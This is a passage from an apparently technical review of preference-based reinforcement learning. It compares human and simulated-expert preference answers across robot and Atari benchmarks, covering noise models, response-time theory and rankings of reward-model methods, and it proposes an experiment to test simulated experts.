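Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation given who answered. The pen answers come from data that Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected for a new preference model in *Preference Transformer*. The researchers judged the clips themselves because they knew the robots well and expected to give better answers than a crowd would. For most tasks, they followed written instructions that deliberately depart from the return. For example, they were to mark down a walking robot that was about to fall or was using only one leg, even if it had travelled further. Following this rule contradicts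 the reward whenever the clumsier robot has the higher return.

Kim and colleagues found that human judges often disagreed with an error-free simulated expert on all the tasks the team checked. In one pair, the simulated expert preferred a four-legged robot that was closer to its goal but had flipped over, while the person preferred the one still on its feet. But the paper doesn't include the judges' instructions for the pen task, so readers can't tell what the judges were looking for there.

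People can judge segments by a criterion other than the written reward and still have the same goal. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge by what they think the agent can do. If so, someone who expects the hand to drop the pen may reject a segment with a high return for that reason alone.

On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one, the policies that An and colleagues trained on these human answers scored 76 and 75 on the two pen datasets. The better of two standard algorithms scored 54 and 51 using the ground-truth reward. Training on answers that mostly contradict the reward apparently led the hand to collect more of it, which might suggest that the answers were sensible.

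However, the method of An and colleagues also rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded behaviour. When the recordings are demonstrations, this can work well whatever the answers are. Yang and colleagues scored 70 and 89 with the same answers, but they too added an imitation term for the pen. They avoided this family of datasets in their main experiments because algorithms that learn from fixed recordings can do well on it even with a wrong reward. A run with shuffled answers would show how much the real answers contributed.

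### The noise model can decide which questions look best

Whether errors depend on the pair also affects which pairs a learner should query. Suppose half of the available pairs have a gap of 1 point and half have a gap of 5. A softmax expert with β = 1 gets 26.9% of the 1-point pairs and 0.7% of the 5-point pairs wrong, or 13.8% overall. A random-flip expert with ε = 0.138 has the same overall error rate. If 90% of the learner's queries are instead 1-point pairs, the softmax expert's error rate rises to 24%, while the random-flip expert's stays at 13.8%.

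This can reverse the ranking of two query methods. Suppose the learner has no idea which segment is better in a close pair, but is already 90% sure about a clear one. The value of a question is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which segment was better:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{order}), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

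The unit is the bit, which is what a fully reliable answer to a fifty-fifty question provides. (The calculation assumes that the learner knows the size of each gap and how the expert errs.)

| Expert | Close pair, order unknown | Clear pair, 90% sure of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Random flips, ε = 0.138 | 0.42 bits | 0.16 bits |

A method that seeks out close pairs learns more than twice as much per question as the other method when the expert is random-flip, but less than half as much when the expert is softmax. A researcher who compared the two methods with only one of these experts would recommend the wrong method for the other expert. The example counts only what the learner finds out about the order of each pair. A softmax expert's mistakes on close pairs also reveal the size of the gap, and counting that information would narrow the difference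 between the two methods.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares two ways of choosing which pairs of trajectories to ask the expert about. The usual method chooses pairs by disagreement and requires no assumption about how the expert errs. The other maximises information gain, which is the quantity $I$ above computed for the whole reward function instead of the order. It can avoid pairs whose answers would stay uncertain even if the reward were known, but only if the assumed noise formula is right.

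Even the ranking of experts by noisiness depends on which pairs they compare. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) lists the six B-Pref experts from least to most noisy and ranks the softmax expert as noisier than the one that gets 10% of its answers wrong. At β = 1, the softmax expert makes more errors only on pairs less than 2.2 points apart. The ranking may well hold in that study, where the learner always asks about pairs on which the reward networks disagree, but it would reverse if the learner asked mostly about pairs that are far apart.

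People with a different goal also contradict the reward more often on close pairs. Suppose a person takes 3 points off for a stumble, so that A is worth 18 to them. They then prefer B to A, which contradicts the reward, but still prefer A to C, in agreement with it. More contradictions on close pairs are therefore evidence against slips alone, but they don't show whether people misjudge the pairs or have a different goal.

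### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about data that most preference datasets don't include:

| Data | Slips | Misjudged pairs | Different goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same pair again | answers change equally often on all pairs | answers change mostly on close pairs | the "wrong" answer comes back |
| Response time | unrelated to whether the answer is wrong | long on the pairs with most errors | short when the choice is easy by the person's own standard |
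| Stated reason | the person corrects the answer | the person is unsure or missed a detail | the person names something the reward leaves out |

The easiest test for the pen would be to ask the same judges the same questions again. Judges who had answered almost at random would repeat about 50 of 100 answers, while judges with a clear criterion might repeat 90. Even 70 repeats would be very unlikely by chance. The judges would need enough time between sessions to forget their answers, and the test wouldn't detect a false impression that they form every time. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement between different people for the walker, but that doesn't replace this test, because two people can each be consistent and still disagree if they have different goals.

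For response times, researchers have a worked-out theory in the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that evidence builds up in small random steps, with an average drift towards the better option, until it reaches one of two barriers and the person decides. In the version that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses, the drift equals the difference in reward, and the choices on their own follow the usual softmax formula. If the barriers are at distance $a$ from the start, then β = 2$a$ and the average decision time for a gap Δ is

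$$\frac{a}{\Delta}\tanh(a\Delta)$$

With β = 1, the decision takes 0.23 units of time for a gap of 1, 0.10 for a gap of 5 and 0.05 for a gap of 10. Choices are almost always correct at both of the larger gaps, so they hardly distinguish the two, but the decision takes half as long for a gap of 10 as for a gap of 5. Response times could therefore help measure large gaps. They could also help test whether people are comparing returns at all. If people decide quickly when the returns are nearly equal, and slowly when the returns differ greatly, they are probably not comparing returns.

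The theory has some support from data. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people answer faster when their preferences are stronger, and that people use response speed to judge how much others want something, for example in bargaining. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) found a relationship between choices and response times in its data, but the established models, including drift diffusion, either didn't match those data or were hard to estimate.

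*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) separates the time for deciding from a fixed time for taking in the question. With video clips, the time for taking in the question probably varies, because viewers can't respond to a stumble in the last half second until they see it. A long response might mean only that the difference between the clips appeared late.

Researchers may already have some of the data they need. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that experiments on other topics often have time stamps from which response times can be recovered. Kim and colleagues published only rough total times, which are at most ten minutes for most of their datasets. Some of these datasets have 500 pairs, which works out to at most 1.2 seconds per pair, even though each clip lasts three seconds.

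Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of a different goal, but people may invent a reason for an answer that was a guess. Reasons are more convincing if they predict the person's answers to new pairs. The reasons Hwang and colleagues used to teach a robot about cubes came from a program, so they don't help here. For the pen, the judges were researchers who could still write down what they were looking for. Someone else could then check how many of the 200 answers follow from that description.

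## Do human and simulated answers train the same behaviour?

People's answers can contradict the ground-truth reward and still train an agent that collects plenty of it. Counting contradictions therefore doesn't settle whether a simulated expert is a good substitute for people, and researchers have to compare the agents trained on each kind of answer. Someone who develops an algorithm with a simulated expert also needs to know whether the algorithm that performs best with it would perform best with people. Even if every algorithm scored differently with the simulated expert than with people, the expert could still be useful for choosing between them, as long as their ranking stayed the same.

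### Three walker tasks, 50 people per pair

Metcalf and colleagues trained the walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, one policy learned from human answers, one from an error-free simulated expert, and one directly from the ground-truth reward. The learner was a version of PEBBLE whose reward networks also learn how the walker's state changes from step to step.

In each of the ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs after reading a description of the task. They could choose either segment, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't tell. The majority answer counted. If the majority couldn't tell, the researchers dropped the pair, which happened at most 27 times in a round. The reward networks trained on a random 100 of the remaining pairs. The participants came from 46 countries.

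These are the average normalised returns before and after the last round, at step 190,000:

| Task | Before: human | Before: simulated | After: human | After: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Walkers trained on human and simulated answers performed about equally well while answers were still coming in. Afterwards, those trained on simulated answers did better on all three tasks. On the stand task, the walker trained on human answers barely improved in the last 310,000 steps. The standard deviations in this period are only 0.03 to 0.05, so luck can't explain the gap on that task.

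The scores also don't show how the walker moves. When trained on human answers, it runs instead of walking, since both its feet leave the ground at once.

The similar averages before the last round conceal an early advantage for people. In the first round, the walker had not yet learned anything about its task, so both experts judged the same clips. From the second round on, the policies differed and so did their clips, which makes the first round the only direct comparison of the answers. The researchers trained policies on that round alone for 20,000 steps:

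| Task | Human and simulated answers that match | Normalised return: human | Normalised return: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Human answers gave better results than simulated ones on every task. The result for run, the hardest task, is weak evidence because even the policy trained on the ground-truth reward had probably learned little by then. A ratio near 1 may only mean that both policies were still poor.

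Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. Two flailing walkers almost never have exactly the same return, so the simulated expert never called a tie, while people often did. This fits the B-Pref results, in which an expert that called close pairs equal sometimes taught a four-legged robot better than one that always chose. The explanation remains a guess because people's answers also differed from the simulated expert's in which segments they preferred. A direct test would give the same 173 usable pairs to a simulated expert with a tie threshold and see how much of the advantage disappears.

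The match rates also understate agreement when people call ties, because the simulated expert never does. If people had called a quarter of the running pairs equal, a 58% match overall would mean 77% agreement on the rest.

### People agreed more as their answers helped less

The researchers measured agreement among the 50 people with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

where $P_o$ is how often two people gave the same answer to a pair and $P_c$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If chance agreement were 35%, that would be a rise from 42% to 64% in how often two people agreed.

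So people agreed least in the round where their answers beat the simulated expert's, and agreed most just before their policies fell behind. Choosing first-round pairs by agreement didn't reliably help either. Training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave 0.55 for stand and 0.56 for walk, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. On run it was slightly better than random (1.08 compared with 1.01). The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three tasks.

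Metcalf and colleagues think people can no longer guide the walker once its behaviour is close to the target, because the clips become hard to tell apart. In that case the votes should have become more split, but they became less split. The researchers also note elsewhere in the paper that judging seems to get easier during training.

The stand task had the largest final gap, and it fits this explanation especially badly. People increasingly preferred one segment to the other, and by the eighth round they agreed strongly on most pairs. Yet over all of training, their answers matched the simulated expert's less on stand than on any other task. People who agree with each other but not with the reward probably share a criterion that the reward leaves out. They might prefer a steady crouch to a wobbly full stretch, while the reward favours torso height. This is also speculation, because nobody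 asked them for their reasons.

Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because a majority vote of 50 people cancels out most independent errors, even if each person picks the better segment only 60% of the time. In practice, a learner usually gets one answer per pair, so its human expert would be much noisier than the one in this study.

### One learner can't produce a ranking

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated experts to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter. Both uses involve comparing methods, but the study tested only one. A ranking based on simulated answers carries over to human answers if the switch lowers the competing methods' scores by similar amounts. Suppose one method scores 0.96 with simulated answers and another scores 0.90. If human answers lower the first score by 0.35 and the second by 0.10, the second method wins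 by 0.80 to 0.61. The study measured the drop for its one method on the stand task, but did not measure it for a competing method.

The paper's closing section makes the more cautious claim that conclusions from simulated experts should carry over to human experts until the final round of answers, but may not afterwards. This is a large exception because benchmarks such as B-Pref compare algorithms by their performance at the end of training.

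The study also had no simulated expert that makes mistakes, so it can't show whether programmed errors bring a simulation closer to people. Researchers often assume they do. In their 2026 study of approval labels, Kim and colleagues added B-Pref's flaws to make the simulated user "more closely resemble real humans". The walker results suggest that random errors would narrow the gap only at some stages of training. In the first round, people taught better than the error-free expert, so randomly flipping some of that expert's answers would probably widen the gap. Near the end, flips might lower the simulated score to the human level, but the cause would differ from whatever limited the policies trained on people's answers.

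### Three reward models with both kinds of answer

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues did compare several methods on human and simulated answers. They tested three kinds of reward model:

- The standard network scores each step from the current state and action alone.
- An LSTM, a network with a memory, also takes earlier steps into account.
- Their own transformer looks at earlier steps too, and gives each step a weight that depends on the whole segment.

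The transformer replaces the plain sum in the preference model with a weighted one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[S(A) - S(B)]}}, \qquad S(A) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

A fall can therefore count for more than a second of ordinary walking. With equal weights and no memory, this is the usual formula.

The policies trained offline, which means that they learned from a fixed set of recordings and never tried anything out. All of them used the same algorithm, IQL, with eight runs per setting. Each cell gives the average score of the standard network, the LSTM and the transformer, in that order:

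| Tasks | Error-free simulated expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 26 / 39 / 50 | 20 / 24 / 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 80 / 86 / 80 | 62 / 71 / 84 |
| Robot arm | 77 / 73 / 78 | 73 / 69 / 75 |

In the maze and robot arm tasks, the networks rank in the same order with human and simulated answers. In hopping and walking, the LSTM scores highest with simulated answers and the transformer with human ones. This difference comes from a single dataset, a mix of expert and mediocre hopping, on which scores varied enormously between runs. Without that dataset, the transformer ranks first and the standard network last with either kind of answer.

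The ranking of methods carries over from simulated to human answers better than the size of the differences between them. In hopping and walking, the transformer beat the standard network by half a point with simulated answers and by 21 points with human ones. A researcher with only the simulated result would reasonably have decided that the transformer wasn't worth using.

Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated experts can mislead. They point to the scores and to the frequent disagreement between their human judges and the simulated expert. They argue that benchmarks built on simulated experts, including B-Pref, may not be enough, and call for a new one designed for preference-based learning.

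However, their human data may make the transformer look better than it is. The answers came from researchers following their own instructions to mark down falls, which favours a model that can single out critical moments. An ordinary user might judge differently.

### A hundred crowd workers and a different winner

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected answers from about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. For most tasks they gathered 2,000 comparisons. They combined two reward models, the standard network and a transformer like the one above, with three offline algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which discourage actions missing from the recordings in different ways.

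Averaged over nine datasets of running, hopping and walking robots, the six combinations finished as follows:

| Combination | Simulated answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, standard network | 74.8 (1st) | 51.9 (5th) |
| IQL, standard network | 73.7 (2nd) | 73.3 (1st) |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (3rd) |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 (4th) | 71.8 (2nd) |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 (5th) | 55.7 (4th) |
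| CQL, standard network | 50.9 (6th) | 50.1 (6th) |

The combination that won with simulated answers came fifth with human ones. Kendall's tau puts a number on how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Six combinations form 15 pairs, of which ten keep their order here and five don't:

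$$\tau = \frac{10 - 5}{15} = 0.33$$

A random ranking would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. Agreement was higher on two other groups of tasks, at 0.73 for the maze and 0.87 for the robot hand.

Much of that agreement concerns the offline algorithms. In the maze and hand tasks, IQL beat CQL and CQL beat TD3BC with both human and simulated answers. The expert mattered more for the reward model, which is usually of more interest in research on learning from preferences. Across nine comparisons (three algorithms on three groups of tasks), the transformer beat the standard network in four with simulated answers and eight with human ones. Some margins were below one point and each score averages only three runs, but the shift is in the same direction as in *Preference Transformer*. Yuan and colleagues suggest that transformers pick up key events in a way closer to human judgement.

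Yuan and colleagues tested only one algorithm in five Atari games, so their results can't be used to rank algorithms. Human answers gave a higher average score than simulated ones in all five games, but the margin was wide only in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Q\*bert. Breakout was one of the games in which human answers had done clearly worse in 2018. The crowd workers were told to prefer the clip with the higher score, which may be why they didn't favour simply hitting the ball, as the earlier contractors had.

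The workers had more guidance than most users would get. They saw five examples with explanations, and the researchers discarded the work of people who disagreed too often with expert answers. In a driving task, these measures brought agreement with the experts to 98%. For the walking robot, workers were again told to rank a fall or a limp below steady walking, regardless of distance. Their answers were therefore fairly careful but followed a different rule from the reward, and that difference probably explains the change in ranking more than mistakes do.

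### What a second team found with the same answers

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reran these comparisons with the same crowd answers and five runs per setting. They added two reward models based on diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove random noise from data. The first, DPR, gives a step a high reward if the network can accurately remove noise added to it, which suggests that the step resembles those in preferred segments. The second, C-DPR, removes noise from each step twice, once treating it as preferred and once as rejected, and bases the reward on how the two results compare.

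The averages below come from the individual results for the nine running, hopping and walking datasets, because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match them:

| Algorithm and expert | Standard | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, simulated | 73.3 | 61.9 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| IQL, human | 72.4 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| TD3BC, simulated | 72.6 | 63.6 | 78.3 | 73.6 |
| TD3BC, human | 45.9 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |

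Both diffusion models, DPR and C-DPR, beat both older models, the standard network and the transformer, with either simulated or human answers. With simulated answers, DPR beats C-DPR and the standard network beats the transformer, but both results are reversed with human answers. Some of these gaps are small, such as the one between DPR and C-DPR under IQL with human answers. With CQL, the diffusion models again beat the older ones, but DPR and C-DPR are too close to rank with simulated answers.

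A researcher who had used only simulated answers would have been right to prefer diffusion models and would probably have picked the wrong one.

The rerun also shows how much chance and small differences in set-up can change these scores. Switching from simulated to human answers again sharply lowered TD3BC's score with the standard network, by 27 points compared with 23 in the first study. TD3BC's good result with the transformer was not reproduced. Its average with human answers fell from 71.8 in the first study to 53.8 in the second, and its score on one hopping dataset fell from 99 to 22, even though Pang and colleagues based their experiments on the code that Yuan and colleagues had released. If two teams can get such different scores from the same answers, a single reversal between human and simulated experts is weak evidence.

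Luu and colleagues' method outperformed a standard method, which learns only from the labelled pairs, with both simulated and human answers. With simulated answers on four robot-arm tasks, their method succeeded 68% of the time and the standard method 31%. With a human expert and a real robot arm, their method lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts and opened a drawer in seven of ten, while the standard method succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task. The comparison is limited because the tasks differed between the two experiments and each method had only ten attempts per task on the real arm.

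### Offline scores can hide bad answers

These studies have the same problem as the robot-hand results. Li, Misra and Kolobov (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms often perform well on popular benchmarks even if every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. The algorithms avoid anything the recordings don't cover, so if most of the recorded behaviour is good, the agent does well whatever the reward.

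Similar scores from human and simulated answers are weak evidence that the answers were equally good, because a method can score fairly well with very little information. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with IQL, DPR scored 65 after learning from just two comparisons and 79 after all 2,000.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* chooses better tasks by replacing the reward with zero, or with its average over the dataset, and looking for tasks where performance drops. A maze with randomly placed goals passes this test. Recordings made up entirely of expert behaviour fail it because an agent can do well on them without reward information.

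### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these comparisons included a simulated expert with programmed errors. The closest is the mislabelling experiment in the 2018 Atari study, which used only one training setup. A decisive experiment would give the same pairs to people, an error-free simulated expert and several error-prone ones, train the same algorithms on each set of answers, and compare how the algorithms rank on each set.

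The methods should differ in how they treat mistakes. Six candidates are PEBBLE's standard reward fitting, RIME's filter, the batch vote, a transformer and the two diffusion models. All six should train the policy with the same algorithm, so that the ranking reflects how they learn the reward. The trajectory pairs should come from fixed recordings, on tasks where a zero reward leads to bad behaviour. As a control, each method should also learn from shuffled human answers. If a method does as well with those as with the unshuffled answers, its score on that task is uninformative.

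The human answers need some care:

- The learner should get individual answers, as it would in practice, with majority votes as a separate condition.
- The screen shouldn't show the return. Cao and colleagues displayed it to their five volunteers as a tiebreaker. They found that most volunteers still preferred the lower-return segment in some comparisons, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that such a display shifts people's answers towards it.
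- If someone fails the attention checks, a new participant should judge exactly the same pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their teaching experiment, which let them compare the groups pair by pair.

The error-prone experts should be simulated with random flips, softmax noise, ties and short-sightedness, separately and combined. The researchers should fit each expert's settings to people's answers on one set of pairs and run the comparison on another. Otherwise the simulated expert might match people only because the researchers had tuned it to the same answers.

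Scoring by the ground-truth reward alone would favour the simulated experts, because they answer from that reward. A second score should come from people who watch the trained agents without knowing which method produced them. Kim and colleagues did this on a small scale for the maze. The evaluators, who were again the researchers, preferred the transformer's agents across 40 trials.

Kendall's tau could then measure how well each simulated ranking matches the human one. Human rankings are noisy too, so the researchers should split the participants into two groups and compare the groups' rankings. Suppose tau between the two groups is 0.8. If the error-free expert's ranking also matches the human one at about 0.8, programmed errors are unnecessary for choosing algorithms. If it matches at only 0.3 and an error-prone expert's ranking matches at 0.7, the errors justify the extra settings they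 require. If both stay near 0.3, the likely cause is their shared assumption that people add up rewards, and the researchers should next test an expert that judges by regret.

Collecting the human answers would take a moderate amount of work, because all the algorithms can reuse the same answers. Six tasks with 1,000 pairs each and five people per pair would require 30,000 answers, or about 83 hours at ten seconds each. Metcalf and colleagues collected about nine times as many answers. Researchers could start with even less work by using the Uni-RLHF data, which already include human and error-free answers and lack only those from error-prone simulated experts.

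A fixed set of pairs can't test algorithms that choose their own questions, and it can't reproduce the gap that Metcalf and colleagues found late in training as the walker's behaviour changed. A smaller second stage would need people to answer questions during training. It could focus on the two or three algorithms whose rankings differed most between human and simulated answers.
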